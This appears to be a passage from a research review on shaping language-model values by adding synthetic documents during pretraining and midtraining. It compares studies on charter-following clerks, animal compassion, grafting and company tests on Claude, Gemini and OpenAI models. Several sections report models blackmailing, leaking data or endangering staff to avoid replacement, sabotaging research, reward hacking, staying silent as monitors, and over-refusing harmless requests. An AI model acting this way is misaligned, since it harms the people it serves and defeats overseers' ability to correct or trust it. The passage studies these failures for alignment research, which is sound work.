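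The case for filtering is stronger when the aim is to keep a model from knowing something. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* cites a study by O'Brien and colleagues that filters pretraining data to remove knowledge, and the study's title reports tamper-resistant safeguards in open-weight models. A model that never learned how to make a certain poison can't explain it in response to a clever prompt, unless the prompt supplies the missing facts. But to refuse a request for the recipe, a model must recognize the request, so it needs some concept of what makes it harmful. A developer could therefore reasonably filter out the recipe and keep news reports about poisonings.

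Filtering out stories about treacherous AI might weaken the association between AI and treachery, but models would still learn about treachery from stories about people.

### When to begin

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), largely the same group that built SafeLM varied when the altered data first appeared. They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. Each model began with safe text only, and they added the rewritten pages, refusals and other safety data at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. They did this with and without harm tags.

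With ordinary generation, the safest base and instruction-tuned models were those that started training on the safety data 20% or 60% of the way through. The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe, which again counts against simple filtering. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning of pretraining worked best, except against prompts that an algorithm had optimized to break each model. Models that started at 20% or 60% were more resistant to those prompts.

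Sam and colleagues also trained linear probes to separate safe from unsafe text. The probes performed better the earlier the safety data began, especially when the data included tags. But as with Laubrock's models, a clear representation did not guarantee better default behaviour. The model with the clearest representation of harm was not the safest under ordinary generation, and it had the advantage mainly when SafeBeam used the tag directly. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that very early safety data may produce shallow rules of thumb, and that a model may absorb the data more deeply after learning general facts about language and the world.

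Models that started on safety data earlier also saw more of it. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that more data didn't consistently make the models safer, so the amount can't fully explain the results. Still, there might be a best amount as well as a best time. To separate the two, they would need to give every model the same number of safety tokens and change only when those tokens arrive. They also appear to have trained only one model for each starting point, and the variation they report in attack results appears to come from repeated sampling, so some of the differences between models could be due to chance.

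The best time may also depend on what the developer wants to teach. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, which adds first-person reflections to documents, found that starting early mattered for a model's values, but adding the reflections near the end of pretraining was enough to help it resist attacks. Results about refusal may therefore be a poor guide to when to start teaching honesty.

### From toxicity to honesty

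All of these methods need a scorer that can judge a passage from its text alone. This works fairly well for toxicity, which Korbak and colleagues define as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that might make a reader leave a discussion. That definition includes people's reactions, so "people find this toxic" and "this is toxic" mean nearly the same thing. Honesty depends on what the speaker believes, so a classifier can't tell from the sentence "The bridge passed its inspection" whether the engineer who wrote it was lying. Intent-following depends on what a user wanted, which may not be in the text.

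A developer could instead train a scorer on people's judgments of which statements are true. But the scorer would probably learn the raters' misconceptions and apply them to billions of tokens. If the raters share a false belief about nutrition, the good tag would appear before that belief on thousands of web pages. The model would then learn to associate the tag with what the raters believe, so the developer would have made this rival concept more salient before post-training began. Korbak and colleagues mention falsehoods among the content they want models to avoid, but none of their three tasks involved truth.

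Refusal is a somewhat better analogy because a competing concept fits most of the same examples. A model could learn "this request sounds dangerous" instead of "this request would cause harm", and it would then refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. SafeLM refused harmless requests at a high rate, which suggests that safety data can strengthen such a competing concept. But people can find these mistakes by reading the model's answers, so the refusal results don't show how a model would behave where human checking fails.

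The finding that bad examples can help seems most likely to carry over. A model that had never read a lie would have trouble learning what makes a statement honest, and deleting every lie from the web would be impossible anyway. Li and colleagues leave testing their result beyond toxicity to future work. To test it for honesty, researchers could use documents that reveal what a speaker knew, such as court records in which a company's internal memos contradict its public statements, or novels in which the narrator exposes a liar. They could tag the lies without asking raters what is true, then check whether a model trained on the tagged documents is more likely to contradict a supervisor who holds a common misconception.

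## Adding documents between pretraining and fine-tuning

Training a model from scratch for every version of the data is expensive, so many researchers start from a finished base model and add synthetic documents during midtraining. They can then fine-tune several copies the same way and check whether the documents change what the copies learn from fine-tuning. These experiments most directly test the selection link in the chain, and those that continue with unrelated training also test persistence.

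### One set of preferences, two explanations

The cheese experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining* used two copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Li and colleagues trained each condition four times, and the two copies reliably generalized to different values. But the added documents alone might have produced part of that difference, before any training on the cheese conversations.

Baines and colleagues looked into this by repeating the experiment on six models. They trained versions of each model with and without the documents, and with and without the cheese conversations. Let T(d, c) be how often a version expresses the value in question, where d is 1 if it trained on the documents and c is 1 if it trained on the conversations. If the documents affect what the model learns from the conversations, then

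[T(1,1) − T(1,0)] − [T(0,1) − T(0,0)] > 0

In words, the conversations should strengthen the value more in a model that has already trained on the documents.

Testing six models on two values gave twelve results, of which six were clearly positive, one was borderline, and five were indistinguishable from zero. The Llama model had an effect of 0.16 for the American value and none for affordability. Mistral Nemo had an effect of 0.20 for affordability and almost none for the American value. Three of the six models trained on documents about American values were more pro-American without the cheese conversations than with them.

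A positive result can therefore be misleading. OLMo was one of those three models, yet it scored 0.09 for the American value. This score can be positive only if the conversations reduced pro-American answers even more in the version without documents. In that case the documents only made the loss smaller, whereas the proposal is meant to produce a gain.

Baines and colleagues trained each condition only once and had to reconstruct some of the original materials, so their failures to find an effect don't refute the original result. Their results do suggest that the documents in the cheese experiment have a fairly dependable direct effect, which teaching by example can explain, and a smaller, less consistent effect on selection.

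### Agents that face replacement

Li and colleagues also tried their method on a more serious problem, *agentic misalignment*, in which a model working as an agent does something harmful to protect itself or its goals. In their test, a model handles a company's email and learns from the messages that it may be replaced. It could prevent this by, for instance, leaking company data or putting an employee in danger.

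The researchers wrote a specification about self-preservation. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgment, and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. They trained two Qwen models on documents about the specification, then on short conversations in which a user asks one question and an assistant answers in line with the specification. The test is quite different, because the model has to use tools, read a lot of material and discover the threat for itself.

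The most demanding baseline is a model trained on the same conversations, including the assistant's written reasoning, but not on the documents. Baines and colleagues later tested the models Li and colleagues released, so there are two sets of figures for how often each model behaved harmfully.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, reported | Qwen2.5-32B, retested | Qwen3-32B, reported | Qwen3-32B, retested |
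|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instruction tuning | 68% | 67.4% | 54% | 50.9% |
| Conversations with reasoning | 48% | 47.9% | 14% | 14.0% |
| Documents, then conversations with reasoning | 5% | 3.3% | 7% | 10.7% |

The result for Qwen2.5 is impressive and replicated well in the retest. For Qwen3, fine-tuning alone prevented most of the harmful behaviour, and adding the documents reduced it by only about three more percentage points in the retest, compared with seven in the original report.

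Li and colleagues found that the documents alone did much less than the documents and conversations together, so the models weren't just repeating behaviour from the documents. The conversations showed an assistant following the specification, and the documents helped the model extend that lesson to a new situation. This is useful to a developer, but because the conversations weren't ambiguous, it doesn't test whether documents can lead a model to learn the intended concept rather than another that fits the same conversations.

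Documents also reduced the amount of fine-tuning needed. Li and colleagues varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. With documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer conversations to reach the same level of safety. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer if the conversations left out the reasoning, and 10 times fewer if they included it. But with enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents. Both versions scored close to zero on this test, so a harder test might still show a difference.

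What the documents explain also seems to matter. Li and colleagues wrote three specifications with the same five rules. One only stated the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one split them into enough subrules to match the length of the version with reasons. Both longer versions reduced harmful behaviour and made the models less likely to twist their own safety rules to justify causing harm. Qwen2.5 twisted its rules this way 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. The reasons would help little if the model were only imitating examples, so this is modest evidence that the documents conveyed a concept.

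### Choosing a crew

To test selection between two rival motives, Baines and colleagues invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. A clerk can follow a charter that determines the right crew without reference to money, or maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

Under the charter, a crew qualifies if it is skilled enough for the voyage, has made fewer than three runs that week, and has any specialty the voyage requires. The job goes to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year. The tiebreakers, in order, are the number of days since each crew's last job, the number of times it has deferred a job that quarter, and its rank in a registry.

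In one training example, a clerk needs a crew for a five-day voyage with three sailors and a difficulty rating of 4. Of the five crews, only Kest has a skill rating of at least 4, so a clerk following the charter would choose Kest. Kest charges 40 coins to mobilize, 20 per sailor per day and 65 for its specialty, a total of 405. The next cheapest crew would cost 510, so a clerk who cares only about profit would also choose Kest. The researchers can make the two motives lead to different choices by changing only the prices.

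The researchers trained base models on documents about clerks who follow the charter, documents about clerks who maximize profit, or unrelated text as a control. They gave all the models the same general instruction tuning, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 crew assignments and tested them on cases where following the charter and maximizing profit required different crews. The table gives the results for GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, after midtraining on 190 million tokens. Each cell shows the percentage of choices that followed the charter, then the percentage that went to the cheapest crew. The remaining answers named another crew or were unreadable.

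| Documents | Before fine-tuning on assignments | Ambiguous assignments only | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 33 / 14 | 90 / 7 | 13 / 82 | 92 / 5 |
| Unrelated text | 16 / 7 | 37 / 55 | 5 / 92 | 77 / 9 |
| Profit | 19 / 30 | 5 / 92 | 0 / 62 | 38 / 46 |

The results in the column for ambiguous assignments are the best evidence for selection in any of these studies. All three models trained on the same assignments, in which both motives always led to the same choice, yet one model followed the charter 90% of the time and another chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

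The figures from before fine-tuning make this more convincing. The charter model and the control then both picked the charter's crew a little more than twice as often as the cheapest one, so the charter documents had hardly changed the balance between the two motives. After the same ambiguous fine-tuning, the charter model followed the charter almost every time, while the control leaned toward profit. If the documents had taught by example, the difference should already have appeared before fine-tuning, as it partly did for the model with profit documents.

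However, many answers were unreadable before fine-tuning, including 57% of the control's. The charter model might already have favoured the charter but lacked the skill to apply it. Fine-tuning would then have taught the skill without selecting anything. About half of the documents also contained worked examples of clerks applying the rules to particular crews, so the test cases were fairly similar to what the model had already seen.

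Model size also matters. Documents had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model in any amount the researchers tried. With charter documents and ambiguous fine-tuning, the 12-billion-parameter version followed the charter 65% of the time and the 27-billion-parameter version 75%, although the larger model also trained on more documents.

### A few conflicting examples

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 ambiguous assignments with cases in which the clerk passed over the charter's crew for the cheapest one. After this change to 2% of the data, the charter model followed the charter 13% of the time, down from 90%. Increasing the documents to a billion tokens raised the rate only to 17%.

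The profit model was more resistant. When 2% of the assignments favoured the charter, it chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92% but still slightly more often than it followed the charter. This model's preference only weakened by Baines and colleagues' figures, although they describe the preference as reversing in both directions. The preference did reverse in both Gemma models with profit documents.

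The charter model was less fragile than the 2% figure suggests. The other 98% of the assignments fitted both motives equally well, so by the earlier Bayesian argument they gave no evidence for either. All 164 examples that distinguished between the motives favoured profit. A sensible learner would probably conclude from them that the clerk cares about profit, whatever its prior beliefs.

Another of their experiments is harder to explain this way. They fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air on a mixture in which 80% of the assignments were ambiguous, 10% favoured the charter and 10% favoured profit. The evidence for the two motives was balanced, so the documents should have determined which one the model learned, but most of their effect disappeared. The model may have learned that clerks sometimes follow one motive and sometimes the other, which fits such a mixture better than either motive alone. Real post-training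 data probably contain similar inconsistencies, because different raters reward different things.

The same sensitivity can also help developers. Without any charter documents, 164 examples that favoured the charter raised the control model's rate of following it from 37% to 77%. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, those examples produced a rate of 85%, compared with 75% from 190 million tokens of documents followed by purely ambiguous fine-tuning. This fits the earlier point that a few carefully checked cases can have as much effect as a far stronger prior. Documents are most valuable where nobody can supply carefully checked labels, but those are also the cases where labels are most likely to be wrong.

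The conflicting examples barely changed how the charter model talked. Baines and colleagues compared the version trained only on ambiguous assignments with the version whose training included the 2% of examples favouring profit. The two had similar knowledge of the charter, recited its rules about equally often, and expressed a similar preference for following rules over making money. They also applied the charter at similar rates to unrelated questions, such as how to choose between two equally qualified nurses. A developer who only interviewed the two models would have had no reason to suspect that one followed the charter seven times as often as the other.

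As the extra cost of the charter's crew rose, the version with ambiguous fine-tuning kept choosing that crew, while the version with conflicting examples abandoned the charter more often. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, telling the model to act as a dispatcher or to follow the charter by name didn't significantly increase charter-following, but giving it the full text of the rules did. The documents had taught the models about the charter, but naming it wasn't enough to make them apply its rules.

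Baines and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in the test of agents facing replacement. They swapped some of the conversations for ones that violated the specification.

| Conversations that oppose the specification | Harmful behaviour in Qwen2.5-32B, with documents | Without documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |

When 20% of the conversations opposed the specification, Qwen2.5 with documents behaved harmfully 67% of the time, no better than a model with only general instruction tuning. Qwen3 was less sensitive and reached that point only when 80% of the conversations opposed the specification. Documents reduced harmful behaviour in both models at every level tested, so they did give protection, but much less than Li and colleagues had reported. Part of the disagreement comes from a graph in the original paper that starts at about 50% for Qwen2.5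 with no opposing examples, which left the rate little room to rise. Another graph in the same paper gives 5%.

### Describing a rule or demonstrating it

A developer can't demonstrate good behaviour in every situation, so it matters whether documents can teach rules that fine-tuning never demonstrates. Baines and colleagues tested this with the weekly limit on runs and the comparison of deferrals, two of the charter's seven rules for choosing a crew. Both rules appeared in the documents, but neither ever decided the answer in the fine-tuning assignments. This time all the assignments clearly favoured the charter over profit.

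The models learned the other five rules almost perfectly with or without documents. On cases that depended on one of the two missing rules, charter documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's score from 19% to 53% and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's from 26% to 37%. This is a real improvement, but GLM-4.5-Air still got about half of these cases wrong, so it can't be relied on to apply a rule, such as the weekly limit, even when it knows it.

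Much of the improvement depended on examples. When the researchers replaced the documents containing worked examples of the two missing rules with the same amount of descriptive text, the improvement shrank. They give the reductions as factors of 0.73 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.35 for Gemma, but don't make clear whether each factor is the share lost or the share that remained.

The researchers wrote the two kinds of document to be as similar as possible. One pair consists of two company memos about correcting records, both covering the rule on deferrals. The descriptive memo explains why the rule exists and warns clerks against skipping it. Only the other memo shows somebody applying the rule to a full set of figures. In its example, four crews have made 14 runs that year and last worked 18 days ago, so the job goes to Pearltide, which has four deferrals.

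In a related experiment, Baines and colleagues removed the worked examples for every rule from the documents used to train the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, leaving only descriptions, then fine-tuned the model on ambiguous assignments. It followed the charter 37% of the time, compared with 65% with the usual documents and 22% for the control, so about a third of the effect remained.

The part of the effect that disappeared looks like teaching by example. The part that remained is more interesting because the model had no worked case to copy and still tended to read the ambiguous assignments as following the charter. But this remaining effect is small and comes from a single training run, and four control versions of the same model scored between 18% and 29%. A description can probably influence selection, but demonstrations account for most of the effect here.

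Baines and colleagues also invented a programming language, Python 4, in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". The documents covered eight of its rules, but the fine-tuning programs used only four. As fine-tuning went on, the models used those four rules more and the other four less. GLM-4.5-Air followed the four omitted rules 75% of the time before fine-tuning, 68% after 256 training examples and 50% after 1,024. One plausible reason is that a thousand correct programs that never use a feature are evidence that programmers don't use it. Post-training that merely leaves out a value might weaken it in the same way.

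These results come from only a few model families, mostly with one training run per condition, and assigning crews is much simpler than being honest. Baines and colleagues also acknowledge that AI companies may have more effective unpublished methods. Their findings are therefore strong evidence that the effect can be fragile, but weaker evidence of how fragile it would be in a company's best model.

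### Reinforcement learning on ambiguous tasks

Baines and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning instead of example answers. They rewarded a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on assignments where the charter and profit favoured the same crew.

When the model answered without writing out its reasoning, the charter version followed the charter only about 8 percentage points more often than the control, and both versions mostly chose the cheapest crew. Supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of ambiguous data had produced a much larger difference. When the model did write out its reasoning, the charter documents gave it a moderate advantage before reinforcement learning, and the training then slightly reduced that advantage.

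The training included no conflicting data, so something else must have favoured profit. Reinforcement learning strengthens a model's existing tendencies when they earn a reward. Even before training, this model chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's crew, and adding up prices may also be easier than applying an ordered list of rules. If so, training selected the motive that was easier to act on, even though the documents had made the other one more familiar.

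The written reasoning fits this explanation. The charter model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it could only have learned from the documents, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

### Tying bad behaviour to a new word

Documents could also prevent fine-tuning from selecting an unwanted character. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new word to a model's vocabulary and trained the model on documents about a special mode with that name. In the documents, AI systems may misbehave in this mode so that researchers can study them, but they behave well outside it. The team then fine-tuned the model to give dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice, with an instruction saying that it was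 in this mode. They hoped the model would attribute the bad advice to the mode and not become a malicious character in general.

This is a good test of selection because the word had no meaning before the documents gave it one. With the same fine-tuning and instruction, adding the documents beforehand reduced a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model's dangerous advice outside the mode from 49% to 21%, and its misalignment on other kinds of question from 41% to 17%. The models still carried over harmless habits from the fine-tuning data, such as answering in German or like Shakespeare, so they hadn't ignored everything they learned in the mode.

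The model with documents was hardly ever misaligned before it was trained on bad advice. The documents therefore helped by limiting how far that training generalised, as the selection explanation predicts, and not by correcting existing misbehaviour. But O'Brien and colleagues also tried documents on harmless subjects, such as a mode in which the assistant relates every question to baking. These had a smaller effect, reducing dangerous advice by about 9 percentage points on average and other misalignment by about 13. So some of the benefit comes from giving the model any special mode to associate with the training, whatever the documents say about it.

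The model also gave dangerous advice outside the intended mode. When the researchers left out the new word and told the model it was in "quarantine mode", it gave dangerous advice 51% of the time. With "simulation mode", it did so 43% of the time. The model had learned to associate bad advice with a range of similar situations, which a user might well mention by accident.

*Inoculation prompting*, a simpler method, worked as well as the documents or better after supervised fine-tuning. Researchers tell the model during fine-tuning that it is an assistant that deliberately gives harmful advice, then leave out that instruction afterwards. This needs no documents because the model already understands the instruction. But in one set of reinforcement learning experiments that rewarded only dangerous advice, the most varied set of documents kept misalignment low outside the special mode in every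 training run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. When the researchers also rewarded the model for following formatting instructions, inoculation prompting again worked better.

Misalignment was lowest with 300 million tokens of documents and rose again by 1.8 billion. The method also did little for a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results for one with 550 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that larger amounts of documents worked less well partly because of *negation neglect*, which Mayne, McKinney and colleagues described in 2026. Models have difficulty learning negated or conditional statements from documents, including those about safety. A document that describes dangerous advice and adds that assistants give it only in a special mode might mainly teach the model that assistants give dangerous advice.

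This is a problem for anyone trying to make honesty salient by contrasting it with rival concepts. A memo that reads "our assistant never tells customers what they want to hear" links the assistant to the rival concept, and only the easily missed word "never" reverses the meaning. Describing only the intended behaviour may be safer, as Baines and colleagues did when they avoided naming and rejecting the profit motive in their charter documents.

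Documents have also failed to limit the effects of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the task was meant to achieve. For *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers wrote about 56,000 documents describing a world in which people see reward hacking by AI as helpful to alignment. A model that believed this might learn to hack rewards without becoming malicious in other situations. According to the paper's title, the documents did not prevent this broader misalignment.

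### What survives later training

Developers who add documents during midtraining must still give the model a lot of unrelated training afterwards. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) examined how this later training affects compassion for animals, a value that rarely appears in ordinary post-training data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct either on documents that presented animal welfare as part of good decision-making or on questions with compassionate answers, then tested it on 26 questions about the treatment of animals.

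The documents led to a score of 76.8%, compared with 40.4% for the questions and answers. After 2,500 examples of unrelated instruction tuning, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, too close to tell apart.

Even the documents' initial advantage doesn't show that they are a better format, because the model learned from every word of the documents but only from the answers in the question-and-answer pairs. It therefore learned from about 27 times as many tokens with the documents (5.12 million) as with the pairs (0.19 million). The researchers also gave the documents to a model that had already been through post-training, which they suggest may explain why the effect faded while those found by Tice and colleagues lasted longer.

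Two of their other results fit the idea that documents can strengthen a concept. Documents saying that AI systems naturally develop empathy for animals made a base model more compassionate than did documents that praised animal welfare without mentioning AI. This supports the earlier suggestion that developers need to connect a value with the assistant. Training on animal welfare also increased compassion for humans, whom the documents never mentioned, and the increase remained after further instruction tuning. Copying examples about animals wouldn't directly produce compassion for humans, although such compassion is also common in ordinary text and easy to bring out.

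The kind of later training matters too. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) started with a model that scored 60.2% for compassion toward animals after midtraining. Fine-tuning it on general helpfulness reduced the score to 35.7%, while fine-tuning on code left it at 65.2%, which was not a significant change. Helpfulness data show an assistant answering everyday questions, many of which could involve animals, and may teach the model that a good answer doesn't mention them. Code has less to do with compassion toward animals, so training on it is less likely to weaken that value.

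Larger models can also lose the effect. Cho, Tice and colleagues (2026) gave a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model about a billion tokens of midtraining, half of them from documents about a constitution. Before any post-training, the model never resorted to blackmail when tested as a company's agent, while a control model did so 19% of the time.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, tested the versions that Cho and colleagues had released after each later stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the model trained on constitutional documents blackmailed 31.5% of the time and the control 37%. With 400 samples per model, that gap could easily be chance. After reinforcement learning the rates were 32.5% and 45%, a difference too large to be sampling chance. Some benefit persisted, but after ordinary post-training a model that had never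 blackmailed did so about a third of the time. The documents had their clearest effect before any supervision could select a concept, which favours teaching by example as the explanation.

Nutter and colleagues propose restoring the effect by *grafting*. They train a base model on documents, record how its weights change, and add the same change to a model that has already been through post-training:

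θ_grafted = θ_post + (θ_documents − θ_base)

Here θ_base is the base model's weights, θ_documents is its weights after training on the documents, and θ_post is the finished assistant's weights. For the Nemotron models, the change added was the difference in weights between the model midtrained with constitutional documents and the one midtrained without them. The grafted model blackmailed 1.2% of the time when this change was added after supervised fine-tuning, and 0.2% when it was added after reinforcement learning.

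Grafting also avoids some of the damage that training on documents can do to a finished assistant. Training Qwen3-14B directly on documents about invented companies and people made it more likely to treat other fictional things as real. On average, it gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, compared with 25% after grafting and 1% for the unmodified model. Such confusion could distort any study that adds documents after post-training, because a change in the model's answers might reflect general damage rather than a new value.

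The low blackmail rates show that the post-trained model could still be made to behave as the documents describe, but not that the behaviour can withstand post-training, because grafting adds the documents' effect after the training that would have eroded it. Nutter and colleagues did no further fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on the grafted Nemotron model. Using a different set of documents and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, they found that a single recorded change could be added to the versions saved at each stage of post-training. A developer could therefore graft the change onto every new version instead of relying on it to last.

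## Tests by AI companies on their own models

Companies that build the largest assistants can train their own base models on added documents, then give them training close to what their products receive. Three of them published results in the first half of 2026. In March, OpenAI reported little benefit outside situations like those in its documents. In May, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) described large benefits in Anthropic's Claude models. In June, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda of Google DeepMind reported that such documents helped Gemini 3 Flash on most tests but were hard to get right.

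| | Claude | Gemini 3 Flash | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Base models of the Sonnet and Haiku classes | Pretrained checkpoint | Pretrained model the size of o4-mini |
| Documents | Discussions of Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, up to about 350 million tokens | Imitation posts, emails and papers about a Gemini with certain good traits | Scenarios in which an AI behaves well, or badly, about 340 million tokens of each |
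| Later training | General chat data, followed in some runs by reinforcement learning for harmlessness | General chat data mixed with conversations that show the traits | Reasoning training on mathematics, code and questions, with no safety training |
| Tests | Blackmail and similar dilemmas, questions about the constitution, automated audits | Clients with delusions, rule-breaking under pressure, threats of replacement, automated audits | Multiple-choice questions, seven chat tests, two groups of agent tests |

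All three teams measured how their models behaved, and two also measured what the models knew about the intended values. None reported probing the models' activations. Their results therefore connect the documents to behaviour after later training, but don't show whether the documents first changed a representation inside the models.

### Claude and its constitution

Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time when it faced replacement in a fictional company, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work. Anthropic now thinks the largely correct explanation is that this behaviour came from pretraining and post-training failed to remove it, rather than that post-training accidentally rewarded it. Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that when a situation falls outside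 that training, the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acts as AIs do in such stories. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

Researchers at Anthropic first fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant resisting *honeypots*, scenarios that give a model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. The transcripts closely resembled the three honeypot tests used for evaluation, yet average misbehaviour on those tests fell only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new transcripts in which the assistant also discussed its values and ethics, and misbehaviour fell to about 3%. The assistant resisted in both sets, so the further improvement came from that discussion.

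A smaller and less similar dataset worked even better. In its conversations, the user faces a dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one, the cybersecurity architect of a power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. The assistant declines to name a figure, suggests automating only the easily reversible measures, and leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid. Three million tokens of such advice reduced misbehaviour as much as 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit. When the researchers skipped the last step of writing the dataset, in which Claude revised each answer to fit the constitution, misbehaviour was 19%.

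These experiments all used chat fine-tuning, which means much of Anthropic's improvement didn't need added documents. To test the effect of documents, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on them and then on general chat data. A large set of constitution documents and stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations in which an AI stays calm or sets a boundary. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. This improvement is harder to attribute to teaching the answers than improvements from documents written around test questions, although the stories still taught by example that AI characters behave well.

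The researchers also rewrote the documents as conversations between a user and the assistant about Claude's values. Models learned the contents of the constitution better from the documents than from the conversations. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model learns facts from documents and habits from chats, so a chat about unfamiliar facts may partly teach it that the assistant makes things up. Models that knew the constitution better also blackmailed less. But those models had trained on different amounts of text, and more training could have independently improved their knowledge of the constitution and reduced blackmail.

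A model can know a lot about Claude without fully identifying with the character. Kutasov and colleagues got different answers when they asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The difference remained after fine-tuning on good answers, and it appeared even in Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether better alignment persists through reinforcement learning by giving the same training to four versions of a Haiku-class model, three of them prepared with constitution documents. The versions that started out better aligned were still better aligned afterwards. However, the researchers chose training environments that target harmlessness, so the rewards reinforced the same values as the documents. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where cheating earns rewards. In a separate experiment, they added tool definitions and more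 complicated instructions to simple safety chats. The model's honeypot scores improved somewhat faster, even though it never needed the tools.

Anthropic says it has aligned every production Claude model since Opus 4.5 using constitution documents, high-quality conversations and varied reinforcement learning. It also changed its training data, environments and rewards in other ways over the same period, so the improvement in released models can't show how much the documents contributed.

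### Documents and conversations in Gemini

McDougall, Conmy and Nanda adapted the method from Li and colleagues' *Model Spec Midtraining*. They started with a short list of good traits and used it to generate documents about a Gemini that has these traits, and conversations in which the assistant shows them while giving difficult advice. They measured the effects of the documents and the conversations separately.

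The four tests were deliberately unlike the conversations, which were single exchanges without tools. In one test, Gemini plays a therapist, and another model plays a client who tries to get it to endorse a delusion. In another, an auditing model has five turns to talk Gemini into violating a trait, and changes its strategy as it goes. The conversations improved results on all four tests, by mild to significant amounts. The documents improved results on most of the tests and often added to the benefit of the conversations. General chat quality and coding ability hardly changed.

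The documents had a clearer advantage in teaching the model to name the traits. The team asked questions such as "What are three important values?" and scored how well the answers matched its list. The first models trained on documents did better on these questions but did not reliably show the traits in conversation. As with the shipping clerks of Baines and colleagues, a model's answers about its values were a poor guide to how it would act.

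Ambiguous data can select the wrong rule. In an early attempt to teach good judgment about when to act, the team wrote examples in which the assistant asks for clarification of an unclear request. The model then asked for clarification of everything, including "What is 1+1?". Every example contained an unclear request, so "always ask" fitted the data as well as "ask when the request is unclear". Because no single example looked wrong, the team built a tool that searches a dataset for patterns that recur too often. It found, for instance, that many answers opened by validating the user's feelings. Removing those answers reduced such openings from 26% to 20%, but did not change how often the model confirmed delusions.

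The team needed many weeks of failed attempts to get midtraining to work, and those attempts often severely damaged the model's abilities. They think starting from a pretrained checkpoint helped, because training a finished assistant on documents could make it forget how to chat or use tools. An agent that has forgotten how to use its tools can look safe because it can't take harmful actions either. The team also recommends mixing ordinary chat data into fine-tuning, for much the same reason.

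The team advises deciding, before writing a document, which trait it should show, what Gemini does in it, and how the reader learns why. They would use the most capable model to criticize and rewrite drafts. They also banned stock plots, such as the frustrated user who finally realizes that Gemini meant well, because a text that mostly criticizes a good action may teach the wrong lesson. They suspect that a list of traits should explain when the traits conflict and when not to follow them. The team formed these impressions by comparing datasets that worked with datasets that didn't, and mostly did not test each recommendation separately.

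### Opposite documents with similar effects

OpenAI trained one copy of its model on 230,000 documents in which an AI chooses the aligned action, a second copy on the same number of documents in which the AI chooses the misaligned action, and a third on neither set. It then trained all three to reason, using supervised examples and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It left out safety training because that could hide or amplify the effect of the documents.

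Tice and colleagues had generated the documents from their own test questions. On those questions, the copy trained on aligned documents did best and the copy trained on misaligned documents did worst. The gap was smaller than the roughly 15 percentage points Tice and colleagues had found, and it shrank further on questions from a safety textbook.

The order did not hold on the chat tests, which measured, among other things, compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec, deception in conversations based on real ChatGPT traffic, and concern for people's long-term well-being. The copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly on five of the seven tests. The aligned-document copy did better on blackmail, and the misaligned-document copy did better on well-being. Both matched or beat the copy without documents on every test, and did substantially better on those two. On the agent tests,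 which included tests for secretly breaking rules and cheating on impossible coding problems, the three copies' averages did not differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made alignment itself more salient. If they instead worked by teaching a model what kind of character an AI is, opposite documents should have opposite effects. The salience explanation is plausible because a document about a bad choice usually conveys what the good choice would have been. For example, one of the misaligned documents imitates a news feature about an AI monitor that notices a security flaw and keeps quiet. To predict it, a model must learn that the monitor should have reported the flaw, and that researchers worry about monitors that don't. The explanation also fits the experiment in which training on abusive forum posts made a model easier to steer away from toxicity.

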